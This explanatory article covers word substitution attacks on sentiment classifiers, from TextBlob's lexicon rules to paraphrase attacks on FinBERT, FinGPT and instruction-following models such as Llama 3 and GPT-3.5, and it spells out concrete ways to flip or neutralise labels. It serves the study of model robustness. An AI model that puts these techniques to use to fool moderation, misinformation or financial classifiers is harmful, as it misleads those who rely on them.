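# Word substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers: replacing opinion words with similar words

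## Sentiment classifiers and what a substitution attack does to them

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text by the opinion it expresses, usually as positive or negative. Companies use these programs on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts too numerous for staff to read. A working classifier labels the review sentence "The acting is wonderful" positive. Replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" can switch the label to negative, although hardly any reader would take the new sentence as a complaint. A word substitution attack searches for replacements of this kind. The word pair in this example comes from *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022).

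An opinion word, such as "wonderful", expresses a positive or negative judgement. The polarity of a word or text is the direction of its judgement, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Some tools score polarity from -1 to +1, so "good" might score 0.5 and "wonderful" 0.9.

### Two kinds of classifier

A lexicon classifier uses a list of opinion words with polarity scores. It looks up each word of the text and combines the scores by fixed rules, for instance by adding them, and adjusts for a preceding "not" or "very". If the lexicon scores "wonderful" at 0.9 and lacks the near-synonym "wondrous", replacing the first with the second lowers the total by 0.9. A sentence with no other opinion word then becomes neutral. If a longer review's only other opinion is a complaint about a slow start, its label now depends on that complaint.

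A trained classifier learns its parameters from data, typically thousands of texts that people have already labelled, instead of using such a list. These classifiers range from early neural networks to large language models. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) describes the usual design, which first turns each word into an embedding vector, a row of numbers that represents the word. A neural network then computes the probability of each label from the whole sequence of vectors. "Wonderful" and "wondrous" have different vectors, so replacing one with the other changes the network's input and may change the label. A word that appears in hundreds of favourable training reviews tends to push the result further towards "positive" than a rare word with the same meaning.

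Two words with similar meanings can be some distance apart inside the classifier. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) takes its permitted replacements from one set of word vectors, adjusted so that words with opposite meanings lie far apart, but its classifiers use another set, so neighbours in the first set can be some distance apart in the second.

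*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that well-trained models usually withstand random word substitutions, and that only a very small share of all possible variants are harmful. Yet a deliberate search found at least one harmful variant for 89.9% of the cases tested on film reviews with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

### The attack, defined

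Write the text x as a sequence of words w₁, …, wₙ, the classifier as f, and the correct label as y. For each word wᵢ there is a set S(wᵢ) of permitted replacements. An attack succeeds if it finds an altered text x' that meets four conditions:

1. f(x) = y, so the classifier is right about the original text.
2. f(x') ≠ y, so it is wrong about the altered one.
3. Each word of x' is either the original word wᵢ or a member of S(wᵢ).
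4. People still assign the label y to x'.

The first condition excludes mistakes that the classifier would make without an attack. Many attacks also limit the number of changes. *SAFER* (2020), for example, lets the attacker replace at most R words.

The number of candidates grows very fast with the number of replaceable words. Ten such words with four alternatives each give 5¹⁰ versions of a text, nearly ten million, and Jia and colleagues put the median for a review in their film-review test set at 10³¹. An attack can't try them all, so it has to choose which ones to test, and its failure doesn't prove that the classifier is safe. Safety in the strict sense means that f(x') = y for every x' that the third condition permits, the property that Bouri and colleagues try to guarantee.

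A computer can check the first three conditions. The fourth requires human readers, but most attacks use a computed measure instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that later papers routinely use for comparison. They want people to give the altered text the same label, find the same meaning in it, and consider the language natural. The formula in the algorithm requires only that a computed similarity between the two texts stay above a threshold.

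An altered text is a valid example if people still find it fluent and read the original sentiment in it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use a stricter standard that also rules out new grammar errors and suspicious-looking changes. Validity matters because, if the attack turns "The acting is wonderful" into "The acting is strange" and the classifier answers "negative", the classifier is arguably right.

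### The opinion lexicon and the replacement dictionary

This work uses two word lists that are easily confused. The opinion lexicon lists the words that carry sentiment. The replacement dictionary lists the words that may replace each word, and S(wᵢ) is its entry for wᵢ. The following invented entries show the difference.

| Word | Opinion lexicon | Replacement dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| charming | positive, +0.7 | delightful, enchanting |
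| dull | negative, -0.6 | boring, tedious |
| film | no entry | movie, picture |

An opinion lexicon cannot supply replacements, because words with the same score can differ in meaning. "Charming" and "gripping" might have the same score, but calling a thriller gripping is not the same as calling it charming. The replacement dictionary does not show which words to replace first, since it does not distinguish opinion words like "charming" from words like "film".

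Opinion words are the obvious targets in an attack on a lexicon classifier, but a trained classifier can react to any word. The example in Jia and colleagues' paper changes "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies", and only the first change involves an opinion word. Many attacks on trained classifiers therefore use the classifier's output, rather than an opinion lexicon, to find the words that matter. A lexicon can also identify words to leave unchanged. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues, lists a rule that forbids replacing sentiment words and negations, in order to protect the meaning.

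The replacement dictionary lists the words an attack may substitute, but a listed word may not fit the sentence. For the review "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee point out that the lexical database WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", though only "commend" fits the sense the reviewer meant.

### What the tester can see

The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the classifier reveals. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels of access, which later papers often call by other names.

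| Access | What the tester has | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | All parameters, so the tester can calculate how the output responds to a change in each word | gradient-based, white-box |
| Scores only | The probability of each label | score-based, soft-label |
| Label only | "Positive" or "negative" | decision-based, hard-label |
| No queries | No output at all while preparing the altered text | blind, transfer-based |

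A query is one request to the classifier for its output on one text. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that queries cost money and that a stream of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. They add that most commercial services return no confidence scores, which would make label-only access the realistic case. But a Microsoft sentiment service did return scores, which Zang and colleagues used to attack it. They attacked a rival service, MeaningCloud, through its labels.

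The number of queries an attack is allowed can greatly change its result. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on long film reviews, it used an average of 1,134 queries per review and reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) limited TextFooler to 100 queries per review on the same kind of task, and it changed the label of only 7.1% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The attack had mostly run out of queries, so the low rate is weak evidence that BERT is robust.

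In 2020, Zang and colleagues found that most attacks without queries had unsatisfactory success rates, but such attacks have since improved. Liu and colleagues prepare their altered texts on four other classifiers, whose scores they can consult freely, and only then submit up to ten finished candidates to the target. This changed the label of 99.1% of the long film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. On 100 reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses, the success rate was 75.3% against Google's commercial service and 64.1% against Alibaba's.

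The same attack also worked on language models that follow instructions. On Yelp reviews, it succeeded in 65.0% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 72.9% against Mistral 7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. These rates count changed labels within a set distance from the original text, without human judgement, so the share of valid examples could be a good deal lower. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Guo and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4o, which newer models have also overtaken.

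### Two measures of the damage

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, and the attack changes the labels of 45 of those 90. The attack success rate is 45/90, or 50%. The classifier is still right about the other 45, so accuracy under attack is 45/100, or 45%.

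*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the two side by side, and one formula connects them:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. One figure alone can mislead. A classifier that gets 60 of the 100 texts right and loses 15 of them to the attack also has 45% accuracy under attack, but the attack success rate is only 25%. Real classifiers can also differ widely in original accuracy. On one set of film-review sentences, Zang and colleagues measured 94.49% for the language model ALBERT and 71.61% for the Microsoft service.

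Papers often report only one of the two measures, accuracy under attack or attack success rate. Accuracy under attack has several names, including "after-attack accuracy" and "adversarial accuracy". Readers who know the original accuracy can calculate either measure from the other. For example, Jin and colleagues report a drop in accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, which is an attack success rate of 85%.

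An attack that is allowed to use looser synonyms or change more words will flip more labels. Roth and colleagues conclude that success rates cannot be used to rank attacks that work under different constraints. This rules out a fair number of the comparisons a reader might make between papers.

### The test sets, and who uses them

Papers on these attacks often use three collections of film reviews. IMDb, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, without the neutral ones. Sanyal and Ren (2024), in *SST2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes*, give its size as 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Rotten Tomatoes, which many papers call MR, contains 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences.

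According to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, SST-2 builds on sentences that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. The MR set that Jin and colleagues use is also Pang and Lee's 2005 collection, so a result that holds on both datasets has not really been confirmed twice. The Hugging Face version of SST-2 also hides the test labels, so a tester who relies on it has to use the 872 validation sentences instead.

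Substitutions are also harder to hide from a reader in short texts, where they make up a larger share of the words. Against BERT, TextFooler replaced 16.7% of the words in MR sentences, which average 20 words, and 6.1% in IMDb reviews, which average 215. That is roughly 3 words per sentence and 13 per review.

Most published tests come from university groups, sometimes with industry partners; Zang and colleagues' team included a researcher from Huawei. A company can also test its own classifier easily, because the open-source toolkit *TextAttack* (2020) includes 16 published attacks, each of which runs with a single command. The reasons for testing go beyond film reviews. Liu and colleagues point to content moderation and misinformation detection, which rely on similar models and where a few changed words might let harmful text through. Jin and colleagues note that adding altered texts to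 the training data can make a classifier more robust.

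## Attacking classifiers that add up opinion words

Anyone who knows the rules of a lexicon classifier can work out an attack on it by hand. One such classifier is the Pattern Analyzer in TextBlob, a free Python library for processing text. According to the *Advanced Usage* page of TextBlob's documentation, it is the default way to score sentiment, and the alternative is a classifier trained on film reviews.

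Oliveira Júnior (2020) worked out the scoring rules of a lexical sentiment classifier from its code and opinion lexicon, then wrote sentences that exploit those rules. The work is described in a doctoral thesis at the University of Brasília, *Estratégias de Ataques Adversariais em um Classificador de Sentimento Léxico*, and in a later journal article, *Adversarial attacks on a lexical sentiment analysis classifier* (Oliveira Júnior, Sousa and colleagues, 2021).

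### How the Pattern Analyzer scores a sentence

The lexicon has a separate entry for each meaning of a word, and the analyzer averages their polarities. "Great" has four entries, with polarities of 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8, so its score is 0.8. The 0.4 is for "great" meaning large. Because the analyzer doesn't distinguish between senses, "great" counts as 0.8 even in "a great distance".

The score of a sentence is the average over its listed words:

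P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n counts only the words that have a score. In "The world is beautiful and great", only "beautiful" (0.85) and "great" (0.8) have scores, so n is 2 and the sentence scores (0.85 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.825.

Two rules adjust a word's score before the analyzer averages the scores. An intensifier multiplies the next word's score by a factor, and the analyzer caps the result at 1. "Very" has a factor of 1.3, which raises "nice" from 0.6 to 0.78. A negation multiplies the next word's score by -0.5, so "not" changes the score of "great" from 0.8 to -0.4. If a negation and an intensifier both precede the word, the analyzer multiplies by -0.5 and divides by the intensifier's factor, so "not very great" scores -0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about -0.31.

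The thesis's main example is "This house is very nice and elegant". "Elegant" scores 0.5, so the sentence scores (1.3 × 0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.64.

A score above 0 means positive, a score below 0 means negative, and 0 means neutral. A sentence without any opinion words from the lexicon also scores 0. An attacker can therefore get praise classified as neutral by writing it in words that the lexicon lacks, without having to make it look like criticism.

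### Four altered sentences

Oliveira Júnior tried this by misspelling opinion words, by replacing them with unlisted synonyms, and by replacing a negation.

| Original | Altered | Score before | Score after | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This house is very nice and elegant | This house is veery niice and eleggant | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The girl is evil | The girl is wicked | -1.0 | 0 | 0 |
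| She is charming | She is seductive | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| It's not beautiful what you are doing Alice | Nothing beautiful what are you doing Alice | -0.425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the house sentence, one extra letter in each of three words hides them from the classifier. TextBlob's own spelling correction restores them, but it also turns "This" into "His". Oliveira Júnior's system translates texts in other languages into English before correcting the spelling. When he put punctuation marks inside the Portuguese words for "very", "pleasant" and "elegant", the translation produced nonsense fragments such as "air" and "leg", and the English correction could not recover the lost words. Correcting the Portuguese before translating it brought the score back to 0.64.

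Spelling correction doesn't help with "wicked", which is spelled correctly but missing from the lexicon. The thesis's remedy is to add it with the same score as "evil", -1.0. This works for "wicked", but the attacker can switch to another synonym that the lexicon lacks.

In the last sentence, the original score is -0.5 × 0.85 = -0.425. The analyzer doesn't treat "nothing" as a negation, so "beautiful" keeps its full 0.85 and the label flips to positive. The source code that zl-wu reproduces in *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* lists only "no", "not", "n't" and "never" as negations. The German edition of the library includes the word for "nothing", as textblob-de's *Source code for textblob_de.sentiments* shows, so its omission from the English edition looks like an oversight. Oliveira Júnior fixes this by adding "nothing" to the code.

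Not all of these would count as valid examples. "Seductive" is a doubtful synonym for "charming" because calling a colleague seductive doesn't mean they are pleasant company, as "charming" would. "Nothing beautiful what are you doing Alice" is not fluent English, but it still exposes a real weakness. The same rules give +0.8 to an ordinary complaint like "There is nothing great about this hotel" if "great" is its only listed word.

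Oliveira Júnior could read the lexicon, so he needed no queries to choose words he knew were absent from it. The four sentences show that the attack is possible, but they don't give a success rate. To measure one, a tester would have to take a large set of ordinary texts and count how many can be reworded with a fitting synonym that the lexicon doesn't list.

### When a missing word flips the label

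If all the opinion words in a text have the same polarity, as in "The girl is evil", replacing them with unlisted synonyms can make the classifier rate the text as neutral but can't reverse its rating. Replacing some of the words leaves the sign of the score unchanged, and replacing all of them gives a score of 0.

Replacing one word can flip the label of a text with mixed opinions. Suppose the lexicon scores "charming" +0.7 and "slow" -0.3. "The film is charming but slow" then averages +0.2, so the classifier labels it positive. If an attacker replaces "charming" with a synonym that the lexicon lacks, only the -0.3 remains and the label becomes negative, though a reader still finds the same praise and reservation in the sentence.

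Let S be the sum of the scores in a positive text, and R the sum of the scores that the attack hides. The remaining scores add up to S − R, so the label turns negative if R is larger than S and neutral if the two are equal. In the film example, S is 0.4 and R is 0.7, so the label turns negative. Dividing by the number of words never changes the sign, so the same condition applies to classifiers that add scores without averaging them.

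With averaging, hiding a positive word can raise the score. If an attacker hides only "elegant" in "very nice and elegant", the score rises from 0.64 to 0.78, because the average no longer includes the weaker compliment.

An attacker can change how a nearly balanced review is classified by replacing only an intensifier. For example, a review might call the room "very nice" and the food "bad". "Very" raises the score of "nice" from 0.6 to 0.78, and "bad" scores -0.7, so the sum is +0.08 and the review is classified as positive. If the attacker replaces "very" with an intensifier that isn't in the lexicon, the sum becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = -0.1 and the review is classified as negative.

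Many test sets have only two labels, so someone who runs a lexicon classifier on them must decide whether a score of 0 counts as positive or negative. That choice determines whether neutralising a text counts as a successful attack. If a score of 0 counts as negative, neutralising a positive review changes its label, but neutralising a negative one does not. The attack success rate would then be much higher on positive texts than on negative ones purely because of this rule.

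Neutralised texts are also hard to notice among the many posts that a classifier already labels neutral. Oliveira Júnior used the Pattern Analyzer in OctopusViz, his system for monitoring Twitter, and collected about 8.4 million posts on COVID-19 between April and September 2020. The analyzer labelled 36.7% of them positive, 18.5% negative and 44.8% neutral.

He also published altered tweets from his own account to see how OctopusViz would display them, and warned that such posts could distort the picture given to decision-makers. Lowering the negative share by one percentage point would require neutralising about 84,000 posts. Retweets make this less far-fetched, since they repeat the original wording and made up three-quarters of the collection. But an attacker may not need synonyms to distort the picture. During the 2018 World Cup, one account that was probably automated sent 6,723 retweets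 within a week, and the analyzer labelled them all positive.

### Word lists in finance

Investors and economists have long measured the tone of news and company reports by counting words from an opinion lexicon, which they usually call a dictionary. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, write that most existing indicators of financial news sentiment still use this method and capture context and negation only partially. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, attributes the popularity of dictionaries to their perceived transparency. An analyst can point to the words that produced a score, which is harder with a neural network. The practice is changing in places. At the European Central Bank, Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*, announce "a new era in sentiment analysis for financial stability".

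Leippold tested how easily such a method breaks. He used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to rewrite sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial and economic sentences that people have labelled by sentiment. He then compared a keyword method with context-aware models, which read each word together with the words around it. One was FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial text. The working paper, also called *Sentiment Spin* (2023), reports a success rate close to 99% against the keyword method on negative sentences, while the context-aware models remained robust.

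The 99% rate is not very surprising after the TextBlob examples. A single sentence has room for only a few of the negative words on the classifier's list, and a fluent writer can say the same thing without them. GPT-3 also had more freedom than a word substitution attack such as TextFooler, because it could rephrase a sentence instead of choosing from a fixed set of replacements. The rate covers only the negative sentences.

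*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes GPT-3's advantage over earlier attack methods as making changes that people don't notice. This is hard to do with bad news, because "loss" is on any list of negative financial words and the phrases that avoid it tend to be euphemisms. If a rewrite avoids the listed words by using milder ones, some readers will think the news is less bad.

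### Rewriting against context-aware models

A later attack overcame the robustness that Leippold found in 2023. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) used the newer GPT-4o to rephrase sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, financial tweets, and financial news. This time they selected the rewrites with the target classifier in mind. The rewrites changed the labels of a substantial share of the texts, both for FinBERT and for FinGPT, a finance model with broader training. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the study in 2026.

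A detailed review of the published version by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure. For each sentence x, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases. Each paraphrase x' then gets a score:

score(x') = similarity of x and x' for GPT-4o / similarity of x and x' for the target

The score is high when GPT-4o represents the two sentences as nearly the same but the target represents them as quite different. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tries up to three of the best candidates.

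Leippold and Can Turetken call this a white-box attack, while tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. But the score requires the target's internal representation of each sentence, which an attacker could not get from a service that returns only labels.

According to tommijohnsen, accuracy on the Financial PhraseBank fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT, which gives attack success rates of about 27% and 21%. FinBERT had been trained on this collection, so it was failing on reworded sentences from its own training data. On the tweets and the news, FinBERT's predictions changed more often, in 54% and 50% of cases. In the master's thesis behind the study, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, Can Türetken (2024) also found FinBERT weaker, with a mean absolute error of up to 0.67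 against 0.48 for FinGPT.

GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the sentiment, so some of them may not be valid examples.

Some of FinBERT's errors look much like those of a lexicon classifier, because a single word outweighs its context. FinBERT labels a sentence about a company that "narrowed its net loss" positive, but the label turns negative if "narrowed" is replaced with "fell" or "dropped", even though a falling loss is also good news. It also reacted to "fall" in a sales forecast that was expected to "fall between" two figures, where the word doesn't mean a decline.

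In the review's opening example, FinBERT-type models can label a sentence positive when it says operating profit "rose" to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million, but label a version with "increased" and "up from" neutral. The review attributes such failures to missing direction words, but this paraphrase contains two, so a change in familiar phrasing seems the better explanation here.

For a trading program, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. If a positive prediction turns neutral, the program loses a reason to buy, but if it turns negative, the program may sell. FinGPT mostly made the milder error. On the tweets, 35% of its positive predictions turned neutral, and on all three collections fewer than 11% turned negative. On the Financial PhraseBank, more than 20% of FinBERT's positive predictions turned negative.

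The attack's success rate also depends on how close the paraphrase must stay to the original. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used the same attack to generate paraphrases of Financial PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT had classified correctly. They measured closeness with a separate model, on a scale where 1 means identical. No paraphrase scored above about 0.97, so a stricter threshold would have reduced the success rate to zero. Within the distances they examined, searching 4 paraphrases per sentence succeeded for about 11% of the sentences, compared with 31% for 25 paraphrases and 39% for all the available ones, typically 35.

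Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also tried to predict which sentences are vulnerable. For each sentence they calculated

Z = γ / √Σ

where γ is the distance between the classifier's score and the point at which the label changes, and √Σ is the furthest that score can move per unit of paraphrase distance. A low Z means that a slight rewording should be enough. In the TextBlob case, S and R play the same two parts, except that there anyone can read them off the lexicon. For FinBERT, Z is an approximation. It ranked a sentence that flipped as more vulnerable than one that didn't in 91% of comparisons, but it exaggerated the danger, putting 97% of sentences within reach when the search succeeded for only 39%.

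For context-aware models too, a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, as with the 2023 result. Newer attacks go further. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) first search for words that mislead the model, then build fluent text around them. They report a 93.4% success rate in tests that included FinBERT and the Financial PhraseBank.

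Word substitution attacks can also harm decisions based on a model's predictions. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) attacked stock prediction models that read tweets. The attack left the original tweets alone and added a quote tweet, a repost with one word replaced. The models then made worse forecasts, and a simulated investment portfolio lost an additional 32%. The models are now old, but the setting is partly realistic because the attacker could post text without being able to edit anyone else's.

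### Companies that avoid listed words

A company can attack a classifier more easily than any outsider can, because it writes its own reports. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, looked for signs that companies choose their words with software in mind. They cite an estimate by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which collects company filings, that bots account for as much as 85% of the documents visited in its archive.

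The study compares two opinion lexicons: a general dictionary from Harvard that researchers had used for many years, and the Loughran-McDonald list, which two finance professors published in 2011 for financial text. In Quartz's *a 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, Tim Loughran says that the list has around 2,300 negative words, including "default" and "indict" but also "petty" and "prone", and that former students at banks and hedge funds thank him for it.

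If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should use fewer of the newly listed words after 2011, but not before. Their use of words on the old Harvard list should not fall in the same way. Cao and colleagues tested this on annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016. They estimated machine readership by counting downloads by known web crawlers and by internet addresses that fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day.

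Their calculation has roughly this form:

share of negative words = b × (machine downloads × after 2011) + c × machine downloads + other factors

A negative b means that companies with more machine readers cut back on negative words after the list appeared. When the study compared each company with itself over time, across about 158,500 filings, b was -0.050 for the Loughran-McDonald words and +0.029 for the Harvard words. Before 2011, companies with many machine downloads and those with few had followed parallel trends.

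Better business results alone are unlikely to explain this, because good news should reduce negative words on both lists. The increase in Harvard words suggests that some companies replaced listed negative words with unlisted ones, but this is a guess. The totals don't show individual replacements, and when the study compared companies within the same industry, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

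In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues add the arrival of BERT in 2018 as a second event. They also find that the effect is stronger among companies with more to gain from a favourable tone, such as those that need outside financing, and among those with less to fear from lawsuits. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they conclude that managers revise their disclosures with machine readers in mind.

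The timing, the incentives and the contrast between the lists all fit deliberate avoidance, but they can't establish what any particular manager intended. A company might have copied its competitors' style or followed an adviser who had read the 2011 paper. It might also have left bad news out rather than reworded it, which would have changed the meaning as well as the words. The download count is an upper bound on machine reading, since a program can fetch a report without anyone analysing its tone.

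The study does not measure an attack success rate either, because it has no original and altered versions of the same report to compare. It does show a problem with testing a lexicon on old texts, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, can't contain attempts to get around an algorithm that didn't yet exist. A word list may therefore perform well on the reports it was built from and less well on those that companies write once they know the list.

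## Compiling the list of opinion words to target

Oliveira Júnior could read the opinion lexicon of the classifier he attacked, so he knew which words to replace. A trained classifier contains no such list, so an attacker who wants to target opinion words has to use a published lexicon or compile one for the texts being attacked.

Errors in the list carry over into the attack. If "underwhelming" is missing, the attack never replaces it, even where it is the only criticism in a review. Listing a word with the wrong polarity can do more harm if the tester also uses the list to check replacements, because a word wrongly listed as positive may then replace real praise.

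### Ratings from people

The most direct method is to ask people how positive or negative each word is. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) did this for *VADER*, a free lexicon classifier designed for social media posts. They started from three older word lists and added emoticons, abbreviations such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh", which gave them over 9,000 candidates. Ten people then rated each candidate from -4 to +4.

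A word stayed on the list if its average rating differed from zero and the standard deviation of its ratings was below 2.5. About 7,500 entries remained. "Great" scores 3.1, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" -2.5. Dividing by 4 converts these scores to the scale from -1 to +1, where "great" gets 0.78, close to its TextBlob score of 0.8.

The raters were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, so Hutto and Gilbert guarded against careless answers. Workers had to pass a reading test and a training session. Each batch of 25 words contained five with known ratings, and Hutto and Gilbert discarded the whole batch if a worker's scores were too far from the known ratings on three of the five. They also asked workers for the score that most other people would choose, which made the ratings agree more closely. Workers earned $0.25 per batch and another $0.25 for accurate work, so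 wages for the whole list probably totaled $1,100 to $2,300.

The method's main weakness is that raters saw each word without a sentence around it. "Catch" is negative in "there's a catch" but neutral when a fisherman sells his catch, and a single score can't represent both meanings. The limit on how much ratings can vary is also loose. If seven raters give a word +2 and three give it -2, the average is +0.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the word stays on the list as mildly positive.

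A rated list also lacks any word that nobody proposed for it. Hutto and Gilbert applied the same scoring rules with four older lexicons to more than 4,000 tweets. Many tweets that expressed an opinion were scored as neutral, presumably because those lexicons lacked emoticons, slang and abbreviations.

### Growth from a few seed words

A dictionary of synonyms can extend a short list of opinion words with little effort. Hu and Liu, in *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* (2004), began with 30 common adjectives whose polarity they knew, including "great", "nice", "bad" and "dull". Their program looked up each adjective from a set of product reviews in WordNet. If a synonym was already on the list, the program gave the adjective the same polarity. Otherwise it looked for a listed antonym and assigned the opposite polarity. The program added each newly labeled adjective to the list and repeated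 the process until a full pass added no words.

The seed "dull" can cause "tedious" to be labeled negative in this way, and "tedious" can then pass that label to its own synonyms. But mistakes spread through the same links. The positive seed "cool" can also mean unfriendly, so a search that ignores senses could label "aloof" positive. If an adjective had both positive and negative relatives, the program used the first polarity it found, so the result depends partly on the order of the search.

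Hu and Liu note that adjectives such as "digital" have no polarity, but their procedure doesn't test for this and labels any adjective positive or negative if it has a synonym or antonym already on the list. The program also handled only adjectives, so it would have missed "masterpiece" and "flop", and it dropped any word that WordNet lacked. Hu and Liu continued to extend the list after 2004. Ten years later, Hutto and Gilbert counted 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words in it.

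Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, in *SENTIWORDNET 3.0* (2010), deal with the problem of senses by scoring each meaning of a word separately. Every sense has a positive, a negative and a neutral score, which add up to 1. In the first version of SentiWordNet, "estimable" was 0.75 positive in the sense of deserving respect and entirely neutral in the sense of something one can estimate. The procedure has four steps:

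1. Take seven clearly positive and seven clearly negative words, and enlarge both groups by following WordNet's links to related senses, over four different distances.
2. Train eight classifiers on the dictionary definitions of the senses in these groups, using two learning methods for each distance.
3. Apply all eight to the definition of every sense in WordNet and average their results.
4. Adjust the scores by following the definitions from word to word, so that a sense becomes more positive if the words that define it are positive.

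The scores therefore depend heavily on how dictionary writers phrase their definitions. The ten most positive entries include "goody-goody", which people use as a mild insult, and the ten most negative include "homeless", which describes a misfortune without passing judgement. Baccianella and colleagues compared their rankings with human scores for about 1,000 senses. The error was 0.28 for positivity and 0.23 for negativity, where 0 is perfect agreement and random order would give about 0.5. This means that roughly a quarter of all pairs of senses were in the wrong order.

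A tester who uses SentiWordNet must also decide which sense of a word the reviewer meant. Averaging over all the senses avoids that decision, but it loses the separate scores for each sense, which are SentiWordNet's main advantage, and produces the same error as TextBlob does with "great".

### Counts and specialist lists

None of these lists can show that a word's polarity depends on the subject. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), gives the example of "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. Counting words in reviews of the right kind solves this. If people have already labelled the reviews, a simple formula is enough:

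polarity = log₂ (frequency in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews)

A result of +1 means the word is twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and -1 means the reverse. The following invented counts for "hilarious" are per 100,000 words.

| Reviews | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies | 80 | 20 | log₂ 4 = +2 |
| Horror films | 10 | 40 | log₂ 0.25 = -2 |
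| Both, in equal amounts | 45 | 30 | log₂ 1.5 = +0.58 |

"Hilarious" is praise in a review of a comedy but usually criticism in a review of a horror film. The combined list gives it a weak positive score, which is too low for comedies and has the wrong sign for horror films.

Turney had no need of labelled reviews. He took two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb, so that the second word supplied some context, and asked the search engine AltaVista how often each phrase appeared within ten words of "excellent" and of "poor":

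polarity = log₂ [ hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ]

The hit counts for "excellent" and "poor" alone correct for one word being more common on the web than the other. An older method, by Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown (1997), relied on conjunctions. "And" tends to join adjectives of the same polarity, as in "simple and well-received", while "but" tends to join adjectives of opposite polarity, as in "simplistic but well-received". Turney reports that this method classified adjectives with 78% to 92% accuracy.

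Counts record which words appear together, so a word that often appears near positive words can score as positive even if it expresses no opinion. In an unfavourable review of a bank, "direct deposits" received one of the highest positive scores, though it is only a banking service. In a five-star review of *The Matrix*, "more evil" scored as strongly negative, although the reviewer was praising the villain. When Turney averaged the phrase scores to classify whole reviews, he got 84% of the car reviews right but only 66% of the film reviews. Film reviews were harder to classify because a good film may contain many unpleasant events, such as murders, whereas the parts of a good car are usually good.

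Rare words cause a different error. Turney added 0.01 to the hits to avoid dividing by zero. If a tester does the same with two equally large sets of reviews, a word that appears three times in the positive set and never in the negative one scores log₂ (3.01/0.01), or about +8.2, which would rank it far above "hilarious". Turney skipped phrases with fewer than four hits near each reference word, and anyone who compiles a list from a small collection needs a much higher minimum.

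Researchers still use corpus methods. *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (2026) replaces the search engine with a small language model trained on the texts under study. The technique measures a word's polarity as the probability that chosen seed words appear near it. An earlier version compared word vectors instead, and its scores were hard to compare between models.

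Experts can also adapt a list to a subject by hand, as Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald did for their 2011 finance list. They went through the common words in companies' annual reports and judged each by its most likely meaning there. The Harvard list had worked poorly because almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative in these reports, including "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not usually negative in finance.

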